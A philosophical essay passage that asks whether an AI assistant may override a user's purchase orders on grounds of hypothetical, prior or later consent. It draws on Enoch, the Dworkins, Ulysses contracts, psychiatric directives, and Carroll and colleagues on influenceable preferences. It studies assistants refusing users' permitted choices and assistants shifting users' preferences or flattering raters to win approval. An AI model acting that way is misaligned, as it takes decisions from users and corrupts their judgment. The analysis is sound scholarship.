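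This is awkward for an assistant that forecasts regret, because a forecast that Ana will be sorry on Friday and glad a week later is about later feelings, which Enoch has just set aside. The assistant would need to know whether her urge to buy tickets at midnight is more like the fear of needles or more like the religion. If Ana thinks of her late-night spending as a bad habit she would like to lose, her refusal to be sensible is fairly shallow. If she is proud of being someone who goes to every concert, her refusal isn't shallow, even if she is often sorry when the bill comes. Purchase records will show the spending and may show the refunds, but the assistant can learn little from them about how Ana sees it.

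### Predicting what she would say and predicting what she cares about

One might object that deep commitments now provide the whole justification, so hypothetical consent is again irrelevant. Enoch's partial answer is that the two are nearly the same, since having a commitment largely means being disposed to act on it under suitable conditions. He also describes a case where they conflict. The Weak-Willed Christian Scientist holds his faith as seriously as anyone, but when he faces death he gives in and asks for a blood transfusion. If he is conscious, Enoch thinks the doctors should clearly treat him. If he is unconscious, his commitments count against the transfusion, while the consent he would have given counts in favour of it. Enoch doesn't know what the doctors should do then. The case seems to him to lie between those of the firm believer and the patient with no objection, which suggests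 that both commitments and hypothetical consent matter.

The philosopher Daniel Brudney would settle such cases differently. *Proxy consent to clinical research participation* explains his view that someone deciding for a person who can't decide should look for what the person would *want done*, given the beliefs and values that run through their life, rather than what they would *choose* at a particular moment. This view favours following the person's faith over their lapse from it.

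Before an assistant can predict whether Ana would consent, its designers have to choose between predicting what she would say and predicting what she cares about. A model trained on her past orders will be best at predicting what she would say, including on nights when her resolve is weak. To predict what she cares about instead, the designers have to decide which parts of her record express her commitments and which are lapses, and they can't determine that from her behaviour.

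People also sometimes object to things done without asking them, even when they would have agreed if asked. Enoch borrows an example from Japa Pallikkathayil in which a colleague who is away from the office would happily lend you his book if you asked, but would resent your taking it without asking. You correctly predict that he would say yes, but that doesn't give you the permission you would have had if you had asked.

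### The salt and the score

The cases so far concern only one of the reasons consent matters. Enoch's daughter worries about his health and sometimes won't pass him the salt at dinner. He appreciates her concern, but sometimes he insists that it is his body and his life, and that he wants the salt. If she still refuses, she violates his autonomy by denying him the last say on a matter that is his to decide, even though nothing he cares about deeply is at stake.

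Enoch distinguishes *sovereignty*, which is control over one's own life, from *non-alienation*, which is living in line with one's own deep commitments and is the value at stake for the Christian Scientist. An act can serve one and violate the other. His later paper, *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, describes a diet he believes in and a dessert he can't resist. When his son takes the dessert away, Enoch's life follows his commitments more closely than it would have, but he has lost control over it. The paper also credits Brudney and his colleague Lantos with drawing much the same distinction in 2011, under other names.

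Three of his five patients are unconscious. They are making no decision that a doctor could overrule, so sovereignty matters much less in their cases.

| Patient | Does treatment overrule a decision? | Does treatment go against a deep commitment? |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious Christian Scientist, refusing | Yes | Yes |
| Conscious Anxious Patient, refusing | Yes | No |
| Unconscious Christian Scientist | No | Yes |
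| Unconscious Anxious Patient | No | No |
| Unconscious patient who would accept | No | No |

Enoch argues that hypothetical consent can sometimes stand in for actual consent where the concern is non-alienation, but never where it is sovereignty. If a decision is mine and I have made it, the fact that I would have decided differently under other conditions is "just neither here nor there". If someone refuses sex, the fact that they would have agreed if calmer or better informed does not make it permissible, because having the last say matters enormously there. Likewise, a dictator who governs exactly as his subjects' deepest commitments require is still a dictator. Enoch suggests that Ronald Dworkin's remark about hypothetical contracts seemed so convincing because contracts, too, are mostly about sovereignty.

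Respecting someone's decision can take a little interpretation. Enoch's example is a composer who seems to have written a wrong note. An editor who corrects it may be respecting her decision about how the piece should go, since the note was a slip of the pen. But if she insists that the note is right, the editor can only try to persuade her. If he changes it anyway, he may be acting out of loyalty to her deeper musical aims, but he can't claim to be respecting her sovereignty.

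Assistants often correct requests that rest on a factual mistake. If Ana orders tickets for a night when the band isn't playing, booking the night it does play probably carries out her order. The same is true of Yudkowsky's Fred, who asks for box A because he mistakenly thinks the diamond is there. If Ana or Fred is told about the mistake and repeats the order, the assistant has nothing left to correct.

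### The user who is there and the user who isn't

An override goes against something the person has said. When the matter is the person's own to decide, every override therefore puts their sovereignty at stake, and hypothetical consent can't answer that concern. Ana is awake, the money is hers, and she has just said what she wants, so even if she would agree on reflection, she hasn't consented to the refusal.

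The claim that a person would have consented still has some value. Enoch points out that consent can make an act less wrong without making it right, as it might when two people agree to a boxing match that ought not to take place. An assistant that stops a purchase Ana thinks of as a relapse wrongs her less than one that stops a purchase she would defend to anybody, because although both deny her the final decision, only the second also goes against what she values.

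Now suppose that Ana is on a long flight without a connection. Her hotel cancels her booking, and the last free room nearby will go within the hour. She has said nothing about this, so the assistant can't override her by acting. It can reasonably ask what she would agree to, and it should ask about *her* rather than about travellers in general. If she boycotts the chain that owns the hotel, it should let the room go, even if she would sleep better there. (Medicine has long experience of predicting the wishes of people who can't speak, and a later section turns to it.)

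Being briefly out of reach shouldn't count for much, though. Enoch says that if the conscious Anxious Patient suddenly passes out, the main problem with giving him the transfusion "has just been solved". That is hard to accept as a general rule. If Ana tells her assistant to keep a subscription running and then falls asleep, it gains no permission to cancel the subscription, because her decision still stands while she sleeps. Enoch's verdict is more plausible in his own case because the patient will die if the doctors wait for him to wake up, whereas most things that assistants do can wait.

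Enoch's later paper *Contrastive consent and third-party coercion* argues that people consent to one thing *rather than* another, which helps explain why asking matters so much. Someone who hands money to a person threatening them prefers paying to being hurt, but that preference doesn't give the person making the threat valid consent. Enoch developed the idea for coercion, but it also applies to predicted consent. Ana might agree, on reflection, that refusing the tickets was better than buying them, but not that refusing was better than sending her a message that said "This is most of what you have left until payday. Shall I go ahead?" An assistant that can send the message has to predict her answer to that second comparison too, and the answer will usually favor the message.

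### Whether having the last say matters in itself

All of this assumes that sovereignty has value apart from non-alienation, a question Enoch left open in 2017. The two may be independently valuable. Or living by one's commitments may be what matters, and having the last say may matter only because people who decide for themselves usually live by their commitments. In that case, sovereignty would matter less as predictions improved. A system that predicted Ana's commitments accurately enough could serve them more reliably than she does, and she would have little to complain about.

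Some philosophers deny that having the last say has value of its own. Enoch names Valdman as one, and disagrees because of cases like the dessert. *Our unwillingness to delegate our important choices to others* offers a case on the other side. A woman has made all her own choices and ended up depressed, drinking and in a job she hates. Asked whether she can find anything of value in her life, she says she is proud of one thing, that she brought about the disaster herself. It is a strange answer, and most people in her place would surely give up some of that control to have a better life. But this doesn't show that having the last say has no value of its own, because something can have such value and still be a poor consolation for a ruined life. The salt and dessert cases are fairer tests because little else is at stake in them.

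A sceptic can explain those cases another way. Perhaps Enoch minds about the salt because he is deeply committed to running his own affairs. He says that some of our deepest commitments about sex concern who gets to decide. If the same is true of money or food, then sovereignty is part of non-alienation for anyone who cares about making their own decisions, and taking a decision away from them also alienates them.

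An assistant that predicts whether a user would endorse an override should predict how she would feel about being overruled as well as about the outcome. Ana can be glad that she still has her 900 dollars and furious that the assistant refused her. For many users, the anger would probably outweigh the relief in small matters.

Schwan, in *Why Decision-making Capacity Matters*, tries to explain why doctors defer to competent patients. He adapts Enoch's cases and adds an everyday one. Hugo has recently started a low-carb diet and is running late for a lunchtime talk. You text to ask whether he wants the salad or the sandwich, and he asks for the sandwich. His colleague Sally, on the same diet, asks for the salad. Bringing Sally the salad respects her decision and serves her diet, but Hugo's decision conflicts with his diet. Schwan thinks competence matters because a person who understands the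 options, sees how they apply to her and can reason about them will probably choose in line with what she cares about. Hugo's text shows that competence doesn't guarantee this, and Schwan objects to treating it as a threshold that settles every question of autonomy once a patient meets it. He thinks that doing so hides conflicts between people's decisions and what they care about, both in patients who meet the threshold and in those who don't.

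Brudney and Lantos go further when a life is at stake. According to *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury*, they hold that a refusal of life-saving treatment should bind doctors only when it fits the values the patient has lived by. They don't think the exercise of choice alone is more valuable than the patient's life. Their view would let doctors treat the conscious Anxious Patient, a case Enoch was unsure about. Their argument depends on how much the patient stands to lose, so it does little to justify an assistant that tries to keep its users from spending a lot on evenings out.

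Justifying an override by the consent a person would have given also requires someone to tell which choices are authentic. *The impossibility of reliably determining the authenticity of desires* argues that nobody can do this reliably from outside, and that a strange decision may give doctors reason to recheck the patient's competence, but not to set the decision aside. *A non-ideal authenticity-based conceptualization of personal autonomy* treats judging authenticity in practice as more feasible, but says that anyone who overrides a patient on grounds of authenticity must also be sufficiently certain and intervene no more than the case justifies.

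### Steering people instead of overruling them

If the problem with an override is that Ana loses the last say, a designer might let her keep it and steer her instead. The assistant would put the tickets at the bottom of the page, or set the cheapest seats as the default. In Enoch's example, a man who keeps kosher but is weak around bacon eats every day in a cafeteria whose owner places the bacon away from eye level. He can still take it, so he keeps his sovereignty, and he eats as his religion requires, so he isn't alienated. Enoch still thinks something is missing, and compares the case to a skilled archer who hits the bullseye by luck. He thinks full autonomy requires that a person's life follow their commitments *because* they were in control of it, and here the best explanation of why the man ate a kosher lunch has to include where the owner put the bacon.

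The loss comes in degrees, and Enoch doesn't claim that every such nudge is wrong. He thinks some autonomy is missing even when the cafeteria announces its policy at the door, or when people steer themselves, such as by keeping chocolate out of their own office. Many readers will find that too strict, because keeping the chocolate away seems like a good way of being in control. His account is more persuasive for steering on the scale that AI allows. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* discusses the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's proposal for a "Choice Engine", an AI system that corrects for a person's particular biases while leaving every option open. It warns that such a system may be right so often that going against it "starts to feel like pride", in which case people could still overrule it but would rarely do so.

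Telling Ana the price of the tickets and the date of her next rent payment isn't steering in this sense. If she then decides against buying them, her own judgment explains the decision.

### Commitments that others have shaped

Hypothetical consent was supposed to identify the commitments that are most Ana's own. But people can identify wholeheartedly with commitments that others have pressed on them. If the woman who goes hungry for her husband and sons is wholly committed to doing so, a system that looked for her deepest commitments would conclude that she consents. Enoch therefore asks whether injustice shaped a preference, as well as whether the person endorses it.

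Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, doubts that a preference's origin can settle whether it is autonomous. He describes a gay man in a homophobic society who always preferred to solve his problems alone. The man grudgingly joins a group of activists because he can't beat oppression alone, and over the years collective work becomes part of what gives his life meaning. Oppression produced his preference for collective work, but the preference seems autonomous. Pettigrew also thinks Enoch's account leads to a circle. Suppose a society raises people to want exactly the roles it will give them. Whether it oppresses them depends partly on whether the preferences it satisfies are really their own, and on Enoch's account that depends on whether the society oppresses them.

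An assistant that picks Ana's music, news and evenings out for five years will have helped to form the tastes it later consults, and its forecasts of her approval may improve because she has grown to fit them. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), which proposes ways of governing AI systems that behave like people, warns that a user who has gradually handed over her judgment may be entirely satisfied with the arrangement, so her satisfaction doesn't show that her decisions are her own. It recommends asking whether she had real alternatives, whether the reasons were hers, and whether she could have disagreed. If the assistant refuses Ana's order on the grounds that she would have agreed to the refusal, it takes away her chance to disagree.

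## Consent given before or after the override

Unlike imagined consent, consent that Ana actually gives might answer the complaint that the decision was hers to make, because giving it is also her decision. She could tell the assistant weeks ahead to refuse purchases like this one, or approve of the refusal afterward. But at midnight, when the assistant has to act, she is telling it to buy.

### Ulysses and the mast

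In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus (Ulysses to the Romans) must sail past the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He wants to hear it and live, so he plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast and orders them to ignore him if he begs them to let him go. People now call an arrangement like this a *Ulysses contract*. Gerald Dworkin discussed the story in his 1972 essay *Paternalism*. He thought the crew could fairly refuse to untie Odysseus even if he said he had changed his mind, since he had asked them to guard against exactly that.

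Ana's earlier instruction works the same way. If she has told the assistant to refuse late-night ticket purchases, it can apply her rule without forecasting how she will feel on Friday. The rule also changes how the refusal affects her sovereignty, in Enoch's sense. She has now made two conflicting decisions, so the assistant goes against one of them whatever it does, whereas without the rule it set aside the only decision she had made.

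Odysseus's case is unusually easy, though. He knew what would tempt him and roughly how long it would last, and he never stopped wanting to get home. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a harder case. Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. She may have given in to temptation, or she may have decided on reflection that the diet is making her miserable. The assistant can't tell when the danger has passed, as Odysseus's crew could.

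As Gerald Dworkin's essay recounts, Mill generally presumed that people judge their own interests best, but he made an exception for someone who tries to decide irrevocably what will be best for them at some distant time. Such a person judges before having the experience and can't correct the judgment afterwards. Mill also thought the law should never enforce a contract by which someone sells themselves into slavery, mainly, on Gerald Dworkin's reading, because it would end the person's freedom to make later choices. A rule about concert tickets that Ana could never change would also take away some of her later choices, though on a vastly smaller scale.

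### What the earlier instruction has to contain

Psychiatry has the most practical experience with such arrangements. A *self-binding directive* is a document in which a patient, while well, asks for treatment in a future crisis even if they refuse it at the time. In *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice*, Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues (2023) reviewed 50 academic articles that argue for or against these directives. They recommend that patients know the risks of the treatments and know that doctors may overrule them in a crisis. They also suggest a template with prompts for when the directive applies, which treatments the patient prefers and how long involuntary treatment may last.

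*Surviving Bipolar* (Kirov, 2025) describes a specific directive. Tania, who had bipolar disorder and wanted a child, knew that pregnancy carried a strong risk of relapse. She decided in advance to have electroconvulsive therapy if she became unwell while pregnant or after the birth.

If Ana tells the assistant "Stop me being silly with money", it has to work out what counts as silly, so it is still acting on a prediction, though now with her permission. If she tells it "Refuse any ticket order over 200 dollars between eleven at night and seven in the morning", it has almost nothing to predict. A clause in a company's terms of service that allows an assistant to act in the user's best interests is even vaguer than Ana's first instruction, and few users will have read it. Gerald Dworkin compared general consent of this kind to a blank cheque and said that it needs carefully defined limits.

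Ana also needs to know how to cancel the rule. Many self-binding directives can't be cancelled during the crisis they were written for, since that would defeat their purpose, but patients can change them when they are well. Ana could have a similar rule that she can cancel at any time, with a delay until noon the next day so that she can't cancel it in time to get tonight's tickets.

Too many safeguards can make a directive useless. The Netherlands has had legal provisions for self-binding directives since 2008, but van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, report that few patients complete one and that doctors rarely provide compulsory care based on one. They attribute this partly to the long and complex procedures for getting legal authorization. An assistant is likely to have the opposite problem, because it can enforce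 a rule instantly and without effort, perhaps years after Ana has forgotten making it. The Dutch interviewees also worried that people seldom update their directives. Ana's rule should have an expiry date, and the assistant should remind her of it from time to time.

### Whose word counts when the present self objects

An ordinary order replaces the one before it. If Ana asks for a window seat and then an aisle seat, she wants the aisle seat. Her rule about tickets is different because it governs her later orders, so just giving one of those orders doesn't cancel it. But suppose she says at midnight that she remembers the rule, is sober, and wants an exception because the band is splitting up. She made the rule to protect herself from impulses, and she may not have considered a farewell concert.

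Stephenson and colleagues separate two kinds of directive that writers often conflate. A *capacity-sensitive* directive overrides a refusal only when the patient lacks the mental capacity to decide about treatment, and a *capacity-insensitive* one overrides a competent refusal too. A capacity-sensitive directive involves soft paternalism at most. According to *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder*, doctors are usually meant to enforce Ulysses contracts when the patient is probably legally competent. Ana's rule likewise applies at midnight, when she is competent.

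Standing and Lawlor (2019), in *Ulysses Contracts in Psychiatric Care*, defend enforcing some contracts of this kind for people with severe episodic illness who have relapsed before. They argue that competence comes in degrees. A patient who refuses treatment may meet the usual standard of competence but still be less competent than when they signed. This is a reason to prefer the earlier decision.

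Thinking clearly when consenting can't be the only thing that matters, though. A man might calmly book a parachute jump and then refuse, terrified, at the door of the plane. He was surely thinking more clearly when he booked it, but nobody may push him out, partly because he never asked anyone to. Even if he had, many people would hesitate, because his refusal protects his body from what others would do to it. Under Ana's rule, the assistant only has to hold back from spending, so enforcing it over her protests is easier to justify than enforcing a rule that forced something on her.

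Following a patient's present refusal can go wrong. Futility Closet's *The Ulysses Contract* (2014) retells the 1982 case of a patient known as J.S., who consented in advance to take part in a psychiatric research programme and later refused to continue. The research unit's lawyers decided that his earlier consent didn't override the refusal, and the unit withdrew him. Once he was back on his usual medication and learned what had happened, he begged for another chance. He wanted the treatment both before and after the episode, but the lawyers followed the refusal he made during it.

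A well-known dispute about earlier and later selves concerns Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student described in 1991 as one of the happiest people he had known. She read mysteries without following the plot, painted much the same picture over and over, and loved peanut butter and jelly sandwiches. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin imagined that while still competent, Margo had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's. If she then caught pneumonia, antibiotics would easily cure it, but the document would rule them out.

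Ronald Dworkin thought the doctors should let Margo die. He distinguished *experiential interests*, such as the pleasure she takes in her sandwiches, from *critical interests*, which concern what a person thinks makes their life good as a whole. He argued that autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives by their own values. Margo can no longer do that, so her present contentment doesn't cancel the decision she made when she could. He called the authority of such earlier decisions *precedent autonomy*.

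The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that people often sign advance directives with little idea of what dementia will be like for them, and that a policy like Ronald Dworkin's gives them no chance to change their minds once they find out. She also doubted that most people care as much as he supposed about giving their lives an overall shape. Many take things as they come, and the pleasures of the moment may matter most to them. She thought doctors should give far more weight to the interests of the patient in front of them, which in Margo's case means curing the pneumonia.

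Dresser's objection about information seems stronger, and Mill's exception for irrevocable decisions supports it. A patient with bipolar disorder who has been through three manic episodes knows what the next will probably be like, but nobody who signs a document like Margo's has been through dementia. Ana is more like the patient with bipolar disorder in this respect, because she has been through many midnights and card bills.

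Margo's case is less useful for deciding what to do when Ana protests, because Ronald Dworkin's argument depends on Margo having lost the ability to replace her old decision with a new one. Ana still has that ability. If she knowingly asked for a rule that she couldn't cancel until noon, the assistant can reasonably hold her to it over concert tickets. If she only asked the assistant to stop her, it should remind her of what she said and then do as she tells it now.

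### What patients say about binding themselves

Most of the 50 articles that Stephenson and colleagues reviewed are conceptual, and only seven include empirical evidence. Thirty-eight include the argument that self-binding directives promote patients' autonomy, and 26 include the argument that they diminish it. Stephenson and colleagues suggest that the two arguments use different meanings of autonomy. A doctor who enforces a directive stops the patient from doing what they want at that moment, but helps them follow their long-term plans.

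*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) used an online survey from late 2017. The charity Bipolar UK sent it to the 20,134 people on its mailing list, and 1,131 patients and carers (5.6%) completed it. Among the 932 patients in the study, 719 (77%) thought it was definitely or probably a good idea for a person's care plan to hold even if they no longer agreed with it during an episode. Another 120 (13%) had no view either way, and 90 (10%) thought it was a bad idea.

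The researchers analysed the reasons that 565 participants gave in their own words. Of the 463 who were in favour, 411 said that illness distorts their thinking. One wrote that they agreed with the idea when they looked back at their last detention, though their views "were very different at the time". Of the 65 who were against, 33 mentioned practical problems with writing and applying a directive, and 26 said that their thinking is still valid when they are unwell.

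These figures probably overstate the support. People who answer a long survey about advance planning are likely to be keener on it than the 94% who didn't, and the question began "Some people think a 'self-binding statement' is a good idea". Most respondents were white British women, and they were well educated. They did have a good idea of what they were endorsing, since 62% of those who gave reasons had been in hospital for their mental health and about a third had been detained there. But the survey presumably reached most of them while they were well, so it measured the views they would hold when signing a directive and gives little evidence of the views they would hold when objecting to it.

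Van Melle and colleagues studied directives that a court could enforce by interviewing seven patients who had one, 13 professionals and a policy expert. Most of the patients and professionals named greater autonomy as the main benefit. The researchers found the patients through the professionals who treated them, so the study may have missed people whose directives had gone badly. The policy expert said that having a directive was enough to keep some patients in treatment voluntarily, because it reminded them of what they wanted. Likewise, an assistant may only need to show Ana her own rule.

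### Refusing to let people hand over a choice

Seventeen articles in the review include the objection that self-binding directives are paternalistic, and seven include the reply that forbidding them is paternalistic. The reply has some force. If a competent adult has seen what her illness does and asks for help against it, a doctor who refuses on the grounds that she ought to keep her options open is substituting the doctor's judgment for hers.

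Cass Sunstein makes the point more generally in *Choosing Not to Choose* (2015). People often prefer to leave a decision to someone else because they are busy, don't know enough or don't want the responsibility. Sunstein also calls it paternalism when an official, employer or company insists that they decide for themselves on the ground that choosing is good for them, since this overrides their choice not to choose.

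Suppose Ana tells her assistant to pick an electricity supplier and not to bother her about it. If it keeps sending her comparison tables because its designers think users should make their own decisions, it is treating her judgment about her own time as worthless. But an assistant needn't accept every delegation. Mill would have said that people who never choose lose the ability, and a company that earns commission from suppliers has its own reasons to want the job. Delegation gives an assistant less authority than a Ulysses contract does. Ana has asked it to decide where she has no view, so if she later says she wants a particular supplier, the assistant should sign her up with that one.

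### Approval that comes later

Parents often act without a child's agreement and expect to get it later. Gerald Dworkin's essay describes this as a wager that the child will eventually see the wisdom of the restrictions. He calls this later agreement *future-oriented consent*, which depends on what the child "will come to welcome, rather than on what he does welcome". For Dworkin, this can justify keeping a child away from the stove, but not restrictions that the child will never come to accept.

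Gerald Dworkin didn't think this argument could simply be extended to adults. It works for children because they lack some of the abilities that decisions require, such as waiting for something better. Some philosophers have argued that adults share these failings, so interfering with them only brings about what they would choose if they were fully rational and doesn't really oppose their will. Dworkin saw nothing to gain from pretending that this isn't interference. He still thought consent was the only acceptable basis for paternalism towards adults, so he relied on a form of hypothetical consent, asking what protections rational people would agree to in advance, as they might take out insurance. He expected them to accept interference mainly with decisions that are dangerous and hard to reverse, or made under great pressure, and to insist on the least restrictive means available.

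Gerald Dworkin's essay also shows why future approval is hard to rely on. A driver may know the accident statistics but say that fastening a seat belt is too much trouble. After a serious crash, he would probably admit that it wouldn't have been. Dworkin points out that this is a prediction of how the driver will later value the consequences, not of what they will be. He adds that people are more reluctant to accept interference when the disagreement is about values.

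An assistant that relies on Ana's later approval is making the same kind of bet as the parent, because at midnight it can only predict that she will approve. If she never does, it has overridden her without the approval it was relying on. Even if she does approve, she may only be forgiving it. If someone reads your private letters and finds a bill you forgot to pay, you may thank them and still object to their reading the letters.

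Gergel and colleagues cite a small body of research in which a substantial proportion of psychiatric patients later thought their involuntary treatment was justified. The treatment had changed the minds of the people judging it, as it was meant to. In the best cases, that is no reason to doubt their approval, because the patients have returned to the views they held before they fell ill. J.S.'s later wish for another chance similarly carries weight because it matched what he had wanted at the start.

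### When the override produces the approval

An override may change what someone values, and they may later approve of it only because of that change. If so, their approval can't show that the override was right, just as an indoctrinated person's gratitude can't show that the indoctrination was right.

Carroll and colleagues state this objection mathematically. Models of AI alignment usually assume that a person has one fixed *reward function*, which scores everything the system might do. Carroll and colleagues instead use a function $R_\theta$ that depends on the person's current state $\theta$, which covers their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change that state, so the person can give the same act a high score now and a low score after they have changed.

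In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which will turn him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing. Bob currently never wants to see such material. Bob the conspiracy theorist always wants to see it, and would want it even if he stopped believing. If the system adds up the scores Bob gives at each moment, it loses 100 points when it first shows him the material and gains 100 each time after that, so converting him is worthwhile by the third step. If only Bob's final opinion counts, converting him is worthwhile immediately. Carroll and colleagues say that judging by final preferences gives a system "carte blanche" to influence people. They think this resembles how chatbots are usually trained, where people rate answers after reading them and the chatbot can earn a good rating by flattering the rater.

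Judging only by a person's initial preferences isn't safe either. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist and later drifts away from those beliefs, a system that serves his original preferences will push him back toward them. This is the formal counterpart of a Ulysses contract that never expires. Carroll and colleagues also adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. A system that serves this initial ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though he hates the life once he has it.

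The same thing can happen on a small scale with Ana's tickets. Suppose that if the assistant buys the tickets, Ana makes friends at the concert and goes to shows with them for the next few months. If it refuses, she puts the 900 dollars towards a deposit on a flat, gets keen on saving and finds her old spending embarrassing. The table gives made-up scores out of ten for how Ana would rate each outcome at midnight, and how she would rate each one later in either case.

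| Who is judging | Assistant buys the tickets | Assistant refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Ana at midnight | 6 | 3 |
| Ana three months later, if it bought them | 8 | 2 |
| Ana three months later, if it refused | 1 | 7 |

If the assistant refuses and later asks Ana whether it was right, she says yes, scoring refusal 7 and buying the tickets 1. If it buys the tickets and later asks, she also says yes, scoring the purchase 8 and refusal 2. Her approval therefore can't justify the override, since she would also have approved of the opposite. An assistant that aims for the highest final score buys the tickets. But if it could raise the 7 to a 9 by sending her weekly messages congratulating her on her savings, it would refuse. Its decision would change because it had found a way to make her more pleased with a refusal, even though nothing about Ana at midnight had changed.

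In the original forecast, by contrast, Ana would be sorry if the assistant bought the tickets and glad if it refused, so both of her later selves prefer the refusal. That agreement is better evidence, though it doesn't settle whose decision it was. Nobody can check it for a single person, because only one of the two futures happens, but a company can do a little better by comparing groups. If it reports that 90% of users later approved of its overrides, it should also report how many approved when it carried out similar orders, since that figure might be 90% too.

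Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing among a person's possible selves, and they find fault with all of them. Their most cautious proposal starts by allowing only a course of action $\pi$ that is *unambiguously desirable*, meaning that

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every state } \theta \text{ the person could reach.}$$

Here $EU_\theta$ is the total score that the person in state $\theta$ would expect to give, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ means the system does nothing. Every version of the person must find the action at least as good as inaction. Among the actions that pass, the system picks one for which no alternative is better for one version without being worse for another. Carroll and colleagues admit that often only inaction passes, as it does in Bob's case.

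In Ana's case, the rule also depends on what counts as doing nothing. If it means leaving the tickets unbought, the assistant may not buy them, because the Ana who took up saving would rate buying lower, so the cautious rule requires an override. If it means carrying out orders as usual, the assistant may not refuse, because both the Ana of midnight and the Ana who goes to the concert prefer buying. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction can be hard to define in practice. For an assistant whose job is to follow orders, choosing the definition comes close to deciding whether it may override them.

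More recent work tries to limit the influence itself. *Constructive Alignment* proposes a budget $B$ for how far a system may shift someone's preferences over a given period and a cap $\delta_{\max}$ on the shift in any one step. These limits would restrict the congratulatory messages, which is an improvement. They would do less about the concert, which Ana asked for and which might change her far more than any message would. The paper is concerned mainly with large or rapid shifts that the system itself drives, especially when they leave the person worse off. But whether Ana became a saver or a concertgoer, she would say that the other outcome would have left her worse off.

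## Liberal neutrality and acting for users' own good

Suppose an assistant could turn Ana into either a saver or a concertgoer, and she would be glad of the result either way. Her later approval can't determine which the assistant should choose. Its developers could decide that saving is the better way to live and design the assistant to encourage it. Many liberal philosophers think a government may not make that kind of decision for its citizens, and a company whose assistant handles money for millions of people is in a somewhat similar position.

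### Neutral reasons and perfectionist reasons

Liberal neutrality usually concerns the reasons for a policy, not its effects, and philosophers call this *neutrality of justification*. A city might close its bars at one in the morning because the neighbours can't sleep, or because the council thinks drinking is a waste of a life. Drinkers go home at the same hour either way, but only the second reason depends on a judgment about how people should live. John Rawls argued in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that neutrality of effect is not achievable in practice, since any set of laws makes some ways of life easier than others. He asked instead that the most basic political arrangements rest on reasons that citizens of different religions and philosophies could all reasonably accept. Ronald Dworkin took a similar view in his essay *Liberalism* (1978), arguing that a government fails to treat its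 citizens as equals if it prefers one conception of the good life to another.

In *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), Jonathan Quong extends the principle to policies that force nobody to do anything, such as subsidising opera tickets because opera enriches people's lives. He asks why the state doesn't give people the money and let them buy tickets if they want them. The likely answer is that officials expect people to spend the money on something worse, and Quong objects to that negative judgment as paternalistic.

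Perfectionists think institutions may promote good lives. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), argues that autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue worthwhile things. A government may therefore support good options and discourage worthless ones. But Raz is wary of coercion, because it invades people's autonomy as a whole, not only the bad choice it targets. His view gives more support to an assistant that tells Ana about good free concerts than to one that blocks her payment.

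Perfectionists also ask why neutrality should apply to the good life but not to justice, when people disagree about justice just as much. Quong answers that people who disagree about justice can still argue from shared ideas, such as fairness and freedom, while people who disagree about the good life may have no shared ideas to argue from. But some disputes about justice probably lack shared ideas too.

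### Whether predicted endorsement is neutral

Acting on predicted endorsement seems to avoid this argument. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagines an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in parks and on lawns. Rawls accepts that if the man would still choose this after careful deliberation, counting grass is good for him. An assistant could likewise find lawns for the grass-counter, help a monk fast and book restaurants for a gourmet, and its developers would need no opinion about any of these pursuits.

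An assistant that acts only on what it predicts its user would endorse also seems to satisfy what philosophers call the *endorsement constraint*. Ronald Dworkin held, in work collected in *Sovereign Virtue* (2000), that nothing improves a person's life against that person's own convictions about what makes it good. If the authorities make an atheist pray, for example, his life doesn't gain whatever value prayer might have for a believer.

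But the constraint requires approval that the person actually gives. Suppose Ana would endorse the refusal if she thought it over carefully, but she never does. Then she hasn't endorsed it, and on Dworkin's view it hasn't made her life better in the sense he cares about. Dworkin also thought that approval doesn't count if the means of securing it weakened the person's ability to judge the change for themselves. That would rule out approval that Ana gives only because the assistant has spent three months congratulating her on her savings.

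Dworkin didn't apply the constraint to helping people get what they already want, so it hardly limits an assistant that corrects only how users pursue their goals.

The constraint may be too strict. A heavy drinker whose family forces him to stop may resent them for the rest of his life but still have twenty healthier years with his children, and it seems likely that those years made his life better in some way. An override that satisfies the constraint could also be wrong. The constraint is about when an intervention can do someone good, and as Groll's case of Bob shows, that doesn't settle whose decision it was to make.

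### The person the conditions describe

Defenders say that acting on predicted endorsement is neutral because the AI judges what is good for Ana by her own standards. But these are the standards she would apply under certain conditions, and someone has to choose the conditions. In *Hayekian behavioral economics*, Sunstein (2021) is unusually explicit about such conditions. He wants public bodies to learn what is good for people from the choices people make when they are consistent, informed, choosing actively, free of behavioural biases and attentive to the whole picture. His modest aim is to have officials rely on choices that people really make.

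The table applies his conditions to two invented people. Marco spends what he earns, travels at a day's notice and does not want to live differently. Teresa gives a third of her income to her church.

| Condition | Marco | Teresa |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | He wants different things on different nights and enjoys that. | She already is. |
| Informed | He would rather not read forty reviews before a trip. | She counts her church's teaching as knowledge, and a system may not. |
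| Choosing actively | He does little else. | She leaves large decisions to the church's elders. |
| Free of biases such as impatience and overoptimism | His impatience is half of what he likes about himself. | Her trust that God will provide looks like overoptimism. |
| Attentive to the whole picture | The whole picture includes his pension, which bores him. | The whole picture includes eternity. |

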